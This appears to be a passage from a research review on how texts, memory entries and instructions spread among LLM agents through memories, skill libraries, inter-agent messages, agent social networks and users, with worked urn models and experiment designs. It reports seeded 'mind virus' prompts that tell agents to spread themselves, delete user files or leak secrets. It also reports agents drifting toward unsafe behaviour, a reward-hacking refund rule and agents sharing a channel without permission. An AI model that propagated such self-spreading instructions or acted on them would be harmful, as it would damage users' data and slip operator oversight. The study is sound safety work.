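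If the model instead kept nearly everything from both parents, no passage would have much of an advantage at first. The prompts would get longer, as programs do in genetic programming, until they reached a length limit. After that, passages that the model was less likely to cut would become more common.

Selection in these systems can be harsh enough to stop passages that harm their agents from spreading. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, a passage that pushed its agent out of the five most profitable would leave no new copies that round. A passage that made little difference to earnings would escape this pressure, so harmless or slightly harmful passages are the most likely to spread.

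Pilgrim and colleagues did not look for such passages, but their condition with random removal would be a good place to test for them. Half of the founding prompts could contain a useless sentence, and the other half could contain the same sentence plus a request to keep it. Earnings play no part in that condition, so if the sentence with the request survived rewording more often over many runs, the request would be the reason.

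## Memories, skills and tool-use habits that one agent system reuses

An agent with a long-term memory does not need a separate program to breed new text from old. It does so in the course of ordinary work, in four steps:

1. The agent finishes a task and stores a record of it, or a lesson drawn from it.
2. When a similar task arrives, the software retrieves that entry and puts it in the agent's context.
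3. The agent follows the entry and does much the same thing again.
4. It stores a record of the new task, which resembles the old entry because the agent's actions did.

Suppose an agent that answers questions about a company's sales once looked up exchange rates before starting, although every figure was in dollars, and the software saved a record of the task. On the next similar question, the software retrieves that record and the agent looks up exchange rates again. The memory now has two records of the lookup, though neither contains an instruction to copy itself. Because the records are filed under different questions, the agent can repeat the lookup on a wider range of tasks.

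Saved skills go through the same cycle. The agent picks a skill by its description, runs it, and stores what it learned as a new skill or a revision of the old one. *Selm* (2026), a system for managing a skill library, can add, edit or delete skills and raise or lower their confidence scores.

### How closely agents follow old entries

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about patient records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. When a new task closely resembled a task retrieved from memory, the agent's output usually resembled the output stored with that task. By itself, this is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks tend to have similar right answers.

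In a second, stronger test, the driving agent received the same retrieved records, but with correct paths in place of its own past outputs. It immediately did better, so errors in the records had been causing new errors. When the agent stored every task, the gap between the two versions widened during the run.

They also compared rules for what to store. The figures are success rates:

| What the agent stored | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
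|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, even though it gave the patient-records agent about 24 times as many entries to draw on.

### An urn with two kinds of entry

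A simple model shows how an entry could take over a memory regardless of how useful it is. Imagine the memory as an urn containing balls marked S and U. In each round, the agent retrieves an entry by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so an entry's chance of retrieval is proportional to its number of copies. If following the entry leads the agent to write another like it, the agent adds a ball with the same mark.

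If the urn starts with one ball of each kind and every draw adds a copy of the ball drawn, both kinds are equally likely to be drawn first, but whichever is drawn first has a two-in-three chance of being drawn again on the second draw. After two draws, S has one, two or three of the four balls, each with probability one-third. Every possible split remains equally likely as drawing continues, so in the long run there is a one-in-five chance that one kind makes up more than 90% of the urn. The two kinds are identical, so any difference in their shares is due to luck. *A Gaussian Process Approximation for a two-color Randomly Reinforced Urns* (Zhang, 2011) proves that in a broad class of such urns the shares settle at a random level. Luck matters most at the beginning. If the urn starts with ten balls of each kind, the chance that one kind ends up with more than 90% is below one in 100,000.

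Now suppose the agent writes a new copy every time it retrieves S, but only 80% of the time when it retrieves U. If n is the number of draws, then on average

dS/dn = S / (S + U)

dU/dn = 0.8 × U / (S + U)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dU/dS = 0.8 × U/S, and therefore

U = C × S^0.8

C depends on the starting numbers and on luck in the early draws. If C is 1, U has about 250 copies when S has 1,000, and about 63,000 when S has a million. U keeps growing, but its share falls from a half to 20% and then to 6%, and Zhang confirms that it eventually approaches zero. The equations don't include usefulness, so S could be the pointless exchange-rate lookup and U a check that catches real mistakes.

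Most real memory systems retrieve the few entries that best match the task instead of drawing at random, so extra copies help mainly by covering more kinds of task or by filling several places in the context. Software that merges duplicates weakens both advantages. The power of 0.8 therefore illustrates the effect of a small difference in copying and is not a forecast for any real system.

All of this happens inside one host, so it belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation.

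### What could make an entry spread without helping

A skill may be retrieved more often because its description is general. One described as "steps to take before any data task" matches more requests than one described as "convert the dates in the payroll file". The general skill often deserves those extra matches, but the search compares descriptions, not results. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested a skill library adapted from a system called AutoRefine. The library turns each task into three extra searches, about strategy, pitfalls and actions, and ranks a skill by its best match to the task or any of those searches, so vague advice has four chances to match.

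An entry can also match more searches if it carries more labels. In Yang, Wu and colleagues' *SelfMem* (2026), the agent decides what to save, merge or delete, and can attach hints that make an entry easier to find. This freedom can improve results. On questions about million-token conversations, the system scored 0.454, against 0.320 for the best alternative. But the agent could also obey an instruction in an entry such as "keep this note when you tidy the memory".

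Some systems delete entries that the agent seldom retrieves, so frequent retrieval protects an entry from deletion and also gives it more chances to be copied. When Xiong and colleagues added this rule to the patient-records agent that stored only correct answers, its memory shrank from 1,012 entries to 302 and its accuracy hardly changed, so retrieval frequency was evidently a reasonable guide to an entry's usefulness there. However, a different rule, which deleted entries with poor results, raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. That rule could delete an entry only after the agent had retrieved it a minimum number of times, so some fairly often retrieved entries were probably lowering accuracy.

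Credit for other entries' successes is perhaps the easiest advantage to gain. The AutoRefine library scores each skill by a formula:

score = (successes / times retrieved) × log(1 + times retrieved)

The second factor prevents a skill with one lucky success from getting a high score, but it also favors skills that the program retrieves often. A skill retrieved 100 times with 60 successes scores 2.8, while one retrieved ten times with nine successes scores 2.2. Up to five skills share the context, and all of them get credit if the agent succeeds, including any that it ignored. Every second round, the program deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the skills that it has retrieved at least three times.

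Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, try to assign credit more exactly. They point out that a raw success rate ranks an entry with one success in one attempt above an entry with 97 in 100. Their system reruns the task with each retrieved entry left out in turn. If the agent still succeeds, the missing entry made no difference. However, an entry's score combines this result with a measure of how the task went overall. When the two are weighted equally, an entry that made no difference to a successful task gets 0.75 out of 1, so an entry retrieved mostly on easy tasks would still score well. Leaving out one entry at a time can also hide the value of a useful entry that has a duplicate, because the agent succeeds as long as either remains.

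*SkillsVote* (2026) takes another approach, splitting each run into smaller tasks and working out which skill the agent actually used for each.

### Errors that return in new entries

In ordinary use, an agent often has no answer key and has to grade its own work. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had three models answer factual questions and then judge their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

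The urn shows how lenient grading could decide which entry wins. Suppose the agent succeeds on 60% of tasks when it follows S and on 90% when it follows U, and stores a new entry only if it passes its own work. As before, it would otherwise copy S every time and U 80% of the time. If it passes all right answers and a fraction ℓ of wrong ones, the number of new entries per retrieval is

S: 0.6 + 0.4ℓ

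U: 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1ℓ)

With a perfect grader, ℓ is 0 and U beats S by 0.72 to 0.6. S overtakes U once ℓ exceeds 0.375. U, the better entry, would therefore still win narrowly at Haiku's rate, but S would win at the rates of the two GPT models.

Asadolahi and colleagues also measured the whole loop in an agent that answered 1,534 questions by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes. It accepted 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones, and it made more mistakes when more of the retrieved episodes were wrong. From these rates, they predicted that wrong entries would settle at 45% of those the agent trusted, and the observed share was 42%. The same calculation would give 28% if bad memories had no effect on later answers. Even so, the agent scored slightly higher with this memory (54.0%) than without one (52.4%).

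They also report that, among wrong entries, the most overrated ones were reused most. This occurred where the software ranked entries by score, and a wrong entry is overrated when its score is high, so the result shows that inflated scores make retrieval more likely. It leaves open whether anything else about an entry gives it a copying advantage separate from its usefulness.

Deleting a bad entry may not remove its error. Wang and colleagues describe how a faulty rule shapes the agent's actions and the program then draws a new rule from the record of those actions. The new rule can contain the old mistake even if the program never processed the original rule. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a similar problem in memories that a model repeatedly rewrites, where claims that were already wrong carry over from one version to the next.

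To test whether keeping rules does harm, Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored the rules they derived with agents that used each rule once and threw it away. Both kinds kept the records of their tasks. After ten rounds of 50 training tasks, the success rates on new tasks were:

| Model and task | Rules discarded | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
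| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Wang and colleagues then looked at whether harmful rules had harmful descendants. They flagged a rule as harmful if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But a sound rule will look harmful if it is used for hard tasks, and its descendants are probably used for hard tasks too, so Wang and colleagues call the pattern descriptive. Their "reproduction coefficient" is the chance that a new rule is flagged if an earlier flagged rule was in the agent's context. They state that it measures how faithfully harm is passed on and does not count offspring.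 An error with a high coefficient could still leave fewer copies than a correct rule.

### Skill libraries and repeated tool calls

Skills that agents write for themselves are often poor. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a benchmark in which such skills lowered the success rate by an average of 1.3 percentage points compared with having no skills. Only one of five set-ups improved. Voyager does better, probably because it can test each skill in its game before saving it.

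A bad skill may also do too little damage to be noticed. Wang and colleagues had a stronger model write pairs of skills with the same intended scope, one correct and one containing a wrong rule. On 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 40% of the time with the correct skills, 23% with none and 20% with the wrong ones. The difference between wrong skills and no skills is one task. If a library's skills were judged by results, detecting this difference would take many more tasks, and the wrong skills could keep spreading in the meantime.

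*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) followed a skill library for agents that operate desktop programs. In the image editor GIMP, agents retrieved skills for tasks other than the ones that had produced them. The system also accepted repeated revisions to some skills that still failed at their original task. Such a skill stays in the library and is reused despite that failure, although it may be helping with the other tasks.

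Evidence on tool-use habits is thinner. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a test that gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, the agent could build a tool for a harmless first task, then faced a second task where using that tool carelessly was dangerous, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. On average, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, sometimes because the tool was flawed and sometimes because they skipped a check when using it. The test shows that agents reuse tools too readily, but it can't show a habit becoming more common because it included only one reuse per tool.

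A habit might also become a rule. In one prompt, Wang and colleagues ask a model to identify what several successful runs have in common, including how they used tools. If the agent looked up exchange rates in every run, the model could recommend the lookup to agents that have never seen the original records.

### Agents that drift

Shao and colleagues also tested whether memory changes an agent's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. A coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it learned. It had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but refused only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. When the researchers told it to treat the memories only as references, it refused 66.9%, which suggests that it had been following them too closely. The experiment did not track individual strategies, so the change may be due more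 to the amount of coding advice in the agent's context than to the spread of any one strategy.

In a second experiment, a customer-service agent went through 100 simulated rounds. Its safety was stable until about round 60, then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then adopted a rule of thumb linking refunds to good ratings. Such a rule could quickly fill an agent's memory, but reward hacking can explain this without the rule having any copying advantage of its own.

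### Measuring the copying advantage

None of these studies measures an entry's copying advantage separately from its usefulness. Researchers could do so by extending the two-part test for selfishness to four versions of an entry, equal in length and on the same topic:

| | Plain wording | Wording that invites copying |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that works | A | B |
| Advice that does nothing | C | D |

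The versions that invite copying might contain the sentence "include this step in your notes on the task", while the plain versions would contain a sentence of the same length without such a request. The researchers would put ten copies of each version into the same memory to limit the effect of early luck, then run the agent on a long series of tasks. They would repeat this with many separate memories.

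For each version, the software would log how often it retrieved an entry, whether the agent followed it, whether a new entry resulted, and how long that entry lasted. Recognising descendants is harder, because agents reword what they store. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) warns that the origins of a skill library's contents tend to get lost. Each version could therefore include a harmless marker, such as a particular colour for a file label, and the markers could be swapped between versions from run to run. Asadolahi and colleagues already use a similar clue to spot bad queries. They look for a name that appears in the query but not in the question, and so probably came from an old memory.

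To measure usefulness separately, the researchers would freeze the memory, run the same tasks with and without each version in the context, and compare success rates. If D and C are equally useless but D leaves more descendants, D's wording gives it a copying advantage. If D also leaves more descendants than A, that advantage outweighs the benefit of good advice. The researchers would also start some memories with none of the four versions to measure how much of the spread is copying bias.

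The experiment should also compare storage rules. If the agent stores everything, being useful gives advice little advantage. If it stores only successes that an outside check confirms, A and B should do much better, and the comparison would show how strict the check has to be for them to overtake D.

Detecting a small advantage would take a lot of data. Telling a copying rate of 85% per retrieval from one of 80% takes about 900 retrievals of each version, even if the retrievals are independent. Retrievals from the same memory aren't independent, because each new copy changes what the agent retrieves next, so running more separate memories would help more than running each one for longer.

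## Ideas and instructions that agents pass to one another

An entry that multiplies in one agent's memory still has only one host. If that agent sends messages or writes shared files, the entry can spread to other agents, and its survival then no longer depends on the first agent's success. Papadopoulos and colleagues published the most direct test of this spread in August 2026. They study "mind viruses", their term for ideas or goals that lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on.

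### A team of coding agents

In one setting, six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. One agent's system prompt, the seed, gave it a belief and told it to spread that belief. This agent could only send messages. The other five could also take tasks from a queue, write and run code, and keep notes in a memory file. The seeds promoted whale welfare, AI welfare, world dominance by one country, or the supremacy of AI over humans.

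At the end of a run, the software told the agents it was about to wipe their contexts and gave them a last turn to write down what mattered to them. A language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried judging the whole run and questioning the agents afterwards, but found those results noisy.

An agent that only retold a whale story and passed it on scored 1. To score 3, it had to come up with arguments or projects of its own. This scoring makes sense for measuring persuasion, but a selfish component only has to be copied, and the scale undercounts copying because an agent can forward a message without believing it.

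The AI-supremacy seed infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Benign seeds spread more widely. In one run with the whale seed, Claude Haiku agents started planning software to translate whale calls and recruited one another to the project. In another run, the AI-supremacy seed led Gemini agents to abandon their assigned work. Truly harmful actions were rare, and only one trial in 20 went as far as sending a command to the cloud host.

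Much of this spread came directly from the seeded agent, which could write to all five teammates. In a second layout it could reach only one, which then had to persuade the others. Infection was much lower, because the belief usually got no further than that first teammate. One agent persuading five others is closer to a broadcast than to replication, which requires the new carriers to pass the text on.

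### A chain of agents with wiped contexts

The other setting tested exactly that. Each agent had its own computer with two files that it could rewrite. One was a memory file, which started empty. The other was an identity file describing the agent's character and standing instructions, which the software inserted into the system prompt at the start of every session. The design imitates OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. The chain worked as follows:

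1. A carrier and a new agent got ten turns each and could exchange messages.
2. A language model checked the new agent's files. The agent counted as infected if the files reflected the text and contained instructions likely to make the agent spread it.
3. The software wiped the infected agent's context but left its files.
4. That agent woke up and met other agents that had never seen the text.

The researchers used the same number of meetings at each step and divided them equally among the current carriers. The share of meetings that ended in infection therefore estimates the chance that a single meeting infects an agent.

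As well as beliefs, they tested four texts that told agents to do something. The actions ranged from saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. All four texts spread at fairly steady rates in both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. How well a carrier spread them depended heavily on where it had saved the text:

| Where the carrier kept the text | Share of carriers | Infected the next agent | Carrier failed to pass it on | New agent did not take it up |
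|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap comes from how often carriers tried to pass the text on. Carriers with the text outside their identity file seldom tried, because they started up without it in their system prompt and often overlooked or dismissed it. When carriers did try, they succeeded about 71% of the time if the text was in their identity file and a little over half the time if it was elsewhere.

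The agents chose where to save the text, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. An agent that put it in a side file may already have been less convinced by it, or may have saved a weaker version. Some of the difference between 55% and 17% may be due to the agent or the wording rather than the file.

### How many contacts the text needs

A text spreads through a large population if each carrier infects more than one other agent on average:

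new carriers per carrier = contacts × chance of infection per contact

A carrier's contacts are the agents without the text that it meets before somebody resets it or it loses the text. If the chance of infection per contact times the average number of contacts is above 1, the number of carriers grows at first, and if it is below 1, the text dies out. For the number to grow, a carrier needs more than 1.8 contacts on average at a 55% chance of infection, and more than 5.9 at 17%.

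| Contacts per carrier | New carriers at 55% | New carriers at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 3.30 | 1.02 |

If each carrier has three contacts, one carrier at the higher rate leads to an average of about 150 new carriers in the tenth generation, compared with about 0.001 at the lower rate. If the mix of carriers stays at 88% and 12%, the overall chance of infection is about 50%, so the number of carriers would stay roughly steady with two contacts per carrier.

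Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee an outbreak. If a chain starts with one carrier, and every carrier has exactly two contacts who each independently have a 55% chance of infection, the chain still has about a two-in-three chance of dying out, because the first few carriers may not infect anyone. With three contacts, that chance falls to about 15%. Growth also slows as the text becomes common, because more of each carrier's contacts already have it. With three random contacts per carrier and the same 55% chance of infection, the number of new carriers stops growing once about 39% of agents have the text.

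The threshold also limits how much a text can harm its carriers and still spread. Operators would not reset carriers early because of a harmless text. But if a text makes its carriers so useless that operators reset them after one meeting instead of three, the number of new carriers per carrier drops from 1.65 to 0.55, which is below the threshold.

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured only the chance of infection. Their software arranged the contacts, pairing agents that mostly had nothing else to do and giving them up to ten turns to talk. The number of such contacts agents have in ordinary use probably varies a great deal.

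### Which agents pass it on

Susceptibility varied sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the text into its identity file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant but less so with an empty identity file. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. This comparison slightly favours the models that resisted, because the researchers had developed the texts on Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, and a text made for one model may work badly on another.

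Harmful content generally spread less well. No harmful ideology spread among Claude Haiku agents in the chain, and a text meant to make agents leak secrets also failed on them after several attempts. But they passed on the text about deleting files, apparently because they thought the deletion was a helpful clean-up. GPT-5.4 agents rejected AI supremacy in the coding team but passed on action texts in the chain. A model that rejects an openly harmful belief may therefore still copy a harmful instruction that it doesn't recognise as harmful.

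Agents were also more likely to become infected if they had an empty identity file, and less likely if they had a coding task. The task helped mostly by distracting carriers, which worked on their project files and didn't mention the text to others. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them respond more suspiciously, and a short warning about self-spreading ideas reduced infection to nearly zero. Most agents in use have work to do, so the infection rates for idle agents probably overstate the danger in ordinary deployments.

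Newer models have replaced all the ones that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested. By November 2026, other researchers were running experiments on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The code for the chain is public, but no one appears to have published an independent replication yet. The exact infection rates are therefore best treated as results for particular models in one artificial setting. The finding that the identity file matters seems more likely to hold for other models and settings, because an instruction that an agent sees every time it starts has more chances to influence it.

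### The message changes but keeps spreading

When a text promoted a belief, the researchers tested whether the belief survived along with the text. They let each carrier read its own files, asked it questions meant to reveal the belief, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. In these runs, an agent counted as infected if its files contained anything likely to be passed on, whether or not the agent still held the original belief.

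For some seeds, the belief faded over ten steps while the infection rate stayed about the same. One seed began as an argument for AI rights and ended as a custom of treating the next agent as real and keeping a record of it, with no position on rights. A seed about American dominance became a remark about how much agents depend on the computer systems they run on.

The original belief looks like a hitchhiker that spread at first because it was in the same text as a request to pass the text on. Any version that lost the request dropped out of the chain, but the text spread just as well without the belief. Similarly, the short story in Hintze's self-replicating models decayed because the models could reproduce without it.

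Copying bias probably contributed to the drift as well. Agents retold the text in their own words, usually in a form they were more likely to accept, and blended it with the helpful character already described in their identity files. The drift alone is therefore not enough to show that selection improved the text, though it does show that a text can keep spreading after losing its makers' message.

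This is some of the best evidence so far for selfish spread among language-model agents. The cryptocurrency advertisement spread even though it was useless to the agents that carried it. Papadopoulos and colleagues also report that, among the texts they could generate, those without a clear and central request to spread soon died out. Both results suggest that the request caused the spread, but a full test would also compare each text with a useful one that contained no such request. Most agents in the chain had no particular job, so the harm to the objective is clearer in the coding team, where agents dropped their tasks.

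### Why exact copying won

The researchers used an evolutionary search to find seeds that kept their content. They ran each candidate through two steps of the chain, kept the best, and had a language model, Kimi K2.5, write variations on them. One solution was a text with an instruction for agents to copy at least part of it word for word. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare these texts to a quine, a computer program whose output is its own code. Exact copying kept the content the same from one agent to the next, and infection rates stayed steady over many steps.

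The scoring partly explains this outcome. Belief seeds scored better if the belief stayed intact, and action seeds scored better if agents performed the action, so a text that lost its content scored poorly even if it spread. In the runs where the belief faded, inexact copies spread about as well as before. Exact copying may therefore do more to preserve a text's content than to help it spread.

A longer experiment came closer to natural selection. The researchers ran the four action texts through 20 steps of 20 meetings each, deleting everything but the identity file between steps. Nobody scored the variants or wrote new ones. Agents sometimes changed the wording when they saved a text, and a version lasted only if it infected another agent.

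All four texts reached the twentieth step. Altered versions of the file-deletion text and of one that secretly marked a programmer's files appeared but soon died out, and most surviving copies matched the originals. The other two texts gradually accumulated changes. The researchers then tested the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each, and some infected more agents than the originals had. One version of the advertisement included an invitation for later carriers to rewrite it.

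These tests show variation, heredity and differences in spread, which are Lewontin's three conditions. The evidence that the versions improved is weaker. With 50 meetings and an infection rate near 50%, the standard error is about seven percentage points, and picking the best of several versions makes an apparent gain more likely to arise by chance. With only twenty meetings per step, chance could also determine which versions survive.

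### Seeds that people made to spread

The study's main limitation is that the researchers created its texts deliberately. They told Kimi to write beliefs that would spread, ran the search for about nine generations in the coding team and usually up to 14 in the chain, and kept what worked. As with a computer worm, the fact that these texts spread is no evidence that ordinary use would produce them.

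Many of the evolved seeds talked about consciousness, survival across memory wipes, and networks of minds. These themes came largely from Kimi, the model that wrote the texts, rather than from selection. When Papadopoulos and colleagues had Kimi write new seeds without selection, consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of them, compared with 99% of the evolved seeds. The science-fiction network theme appeared in 86% of the new seeds and 79% of the evolved ones. The themes may still help seeds spread, since harmful seeds usually spread less well after the researchers removed the themes, but some seeds spread well without them. Similar themes occur in AI personas that human users have spread.

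The results also suggest two obstacles to a spreading text arising by accident. The text seems to need an explicit request to be passed on, because weaker hints fade out, and it spreads much better if the agent puts the request somewhere it looks every time it starts. A text could acquire both by chance, but it would not spread until it had the request, so there may be no gradual path from an ordinary remark to a text that spreads.

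However, a text can spread in a setting it wasn't specifically tuned for. Three of the seeds that the researchers had evolved for the coding team also lasted ten steps in the chain, even though they hadn't been selected to survive a memory wipe. Agents held the beliefs from these seeds only weakly, and even more weakly later in the chain. The researchers found the seeds by searching for texts that spread, so this result is little evidence of how often such a text would arise by chance.

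### Social networks for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seems a good place to look for an accidental case because it has tens of thousands of agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues first built a small private imitation of the site and had six agents fill it with posts. A new agent then browsed the imitation site with the seed post as the latest entry. If that agent became infected, the software wiped its context, moved the site's clock forward two hours, and let it post again. The chain continued only if the new post infected another agent.

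Some seeds infected the first agent, but none spread to a second because the first agent's posts diluted them too much. This happened even when the content was harmless and the agents had empty identity files. Agents distrusted social media posts, had many other posts to read, and mixed the seed with whatever else was under discussion. The researchers had some success only when an ordinary script, rather than the agent, wrote the text into the identity file. About 60% of attempts then got through one step on Gemini 3 Flash, but the same text failed on Claude Haiku 4.5.

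Next they searched real Moltbook posts up to March 18, 2026. Removing one large spam campaign left about 700,000 posts. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to about 2,000 apparent attempts to spread something, by about 400 authors. They then looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

In nearly every case, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts. The most prominent attempt was a request that agents post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation. Seven accounts that posted in close synchrony produced most of the traffic. A few other agents complied, but they stopped once the seven accounts did. A mock religion drew more independent activity, which continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down, but some of that activity may have come from human owners who had read about the religion elsewhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded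 that there was probably no successful spread from agent to agent. They used keywords to search for explicit attempts, so they could easily have missed a subtle text that spread without an explicit request.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with dramatic stories from the site. OpenClaw agents wake up at regular intervals, so irregular gaps between posts suggest that a person intervened. Li applied this test to 226,938 posts and found that people had overwhelmingly driven the famous episodes in which agents seemed to found religions or turn against humanity.

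The agents' poor memory may explain why so little spread. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) argues that agents on Moltbook keep almost nothing they read there from one visit to the next. An agent that forgets a text before its next visit has no further chances to pass it on, which makes the threshold for spread harder to reach.

Moods don't seem to spread on Moltbook either. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, examined almost 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments. Negative posts drew many more replies than others, but the replies were mostly neutral, and negativity showed little sign of carrying over from one day to the next. A post that attracts attention therefore spreads only if the agents that notice it also reproduce it.

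### A bias that weakens at every step

The texts described so far all spread openly. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a preference could spread without being mentioned. The test relied on the fact that, in a given model, a preference for certain numbers goes along with a preference for certain unrelated things. In one small model, for example, telling an agent to love the number 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

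Researchers put six copies of a model in a line and told the first to favour a particular number and spread its enthusiasm for it. Each agent passed a message to the next. They then asked every agent for its favourite animal, excluding the few conversations that had mentioned the target animal.

Talking about almost any number changed the answers, so the fairest comparison is with conversations about random numbers. With the ten numbers most strongly linked to lions, the first agent named the lion on average 20.2 times as often as with random numbers. For the next five agents, the ratios were 6.3, 5.0, 3.3, 2.0 and 2.1. The most strongly linked numbers still had a statistically significant effect on the last agent for only three of the ten target animals.

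The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In lines of three agents, the researchers compared numbers linked to more truthful answers with numbers linked to less truthful ones. The average difference in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third.

The animal bias generally weakened as it passed from agent to agent, much as repeated model merging dilutes a change, and nothing restored its strength. When agents copy a paragraph word for word, by contrast, the tenth copy can work as well as the first. A bias like this could influence a small group, but it probably can't keep spreading through a large one unless agents also write down and repeat the number that causes it.

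The researchers had also chosen the number and told the first agent to promote it, so the lion preference was another hitchhiker. The experiment used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are much less capable than current ones. A number linked to lions in one model may have no such link in another, which would stop the bias from spreading through a group of agents that run on different models.

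### Notes that other agents find

Agents can also pass on information unintentionally. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a place to store notes. Two of the agents each had half the numbers needed for one answer. No instruction mentioned other agents, and the storage appeared private, though all four agents shared it.

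GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs, and in 49 of them the two agents that each had half of a problem both got the right answer. When the researchers gave each agent separate storage but kept the instructions the same, no pair did. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and got nearly the same results. Both agents succeeded in 47 runs with shared storage and in none with separate storage.

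The sharing depended on a sentence telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without it, GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in only one run in 50 in both versions of the experiment. Nearly all agents looked at the storage at the start, when it was empty, but agents given the instruction looked again after their partner had written something. An instruction unrelated to spreading can therefore greatly increase the number of contacts through which something could spread.

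How often agents shared varied widely between models. In the original version, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents also read one another's entries in every valid run, GPT-5.4 mini agents did so in about half, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini agents (three models) rarely or never did. The agents that seldom shared mostly didn't write their results down. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 agents with half a problem wrote something in only nine of 50 runs. But across both versions, there were 501 runs in which an agent saw someone else's entry in a list of the storage, and in 493 of them an agent read such an entry.

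An agent can read an entry without adopting it. In one run, an agent opened a note with the same label as its own, found another agent's answer to a different problem, recognised that the answer was wrong for its own problem, and kept its own result. The useful entries served the objective, and the experiment gave the agents that read them no reason to pass them on. The experiment therefore demonstrates a route for copying, but not a replicator that uses it.

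There is also no evidence that agents wrote in order to be read. GPT-6 Astra agents wrote intermediate results in every run, whether or not others could see them, as if they were keeping notes. That could make shared storage riskier than a social network, because an agent that mistakes an entry for its own old note may be less suspicious of it than of a stranger's post. Unplanned channels also occur outside such experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a message board that agents had shared without permission when they were supposed to be isolated.

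An experiment on accidental origins could build on this set-up by giving many agents ordinary tasks and shared storage that lasts across sessions, but no seed. Researchers would look for entries that agents read and then write out again, and test whether those entries are useful. If a useless entry kept spreading through many agents, and spread again when researchers placed it in fresh storage, that would be the first good evidence of a selfish component that nobody had designed.

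## Patterns carried by users and training data

People can also carry text from one AI system to another. In 2025, some ChatGPT users began posting messages that their chatbots had written. Some of these messages were prompts meant to bring out the same persona, a character with its own name, style and professed interests, in other people's chatbots. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, called these characters "spiral personas" because they wrote so much about spirals.

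### From long chats to seeds and spores

Lopez describes a typical sequence, although the order and timing varied:

1. After long conversations, a user reports that their AI has "awakened". Some of these users started with a prompt they had found online.
2. The user posts a manifesto by the persona on Reddit, often signed by both of them.
3. The pair starts a project, such as a forum, a campaign for AI rights, or texts for others to use. "Seeds" are short prompts designed to bring out a spiral persona in a new chat. "Spores" are files that describe one particular persona so that someone can recreate it.
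4. The model ends up writing nearly everything the user posts. Some users paste messages back and forth so that two personas can talk.

Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand, possibly thousands. She found almost no cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a sharp increase at the start of April. About half of the few seeds she tried on ChatGPT 5 produced a persona of the right kind. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* found that about 30% of personas went on to a project. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025.

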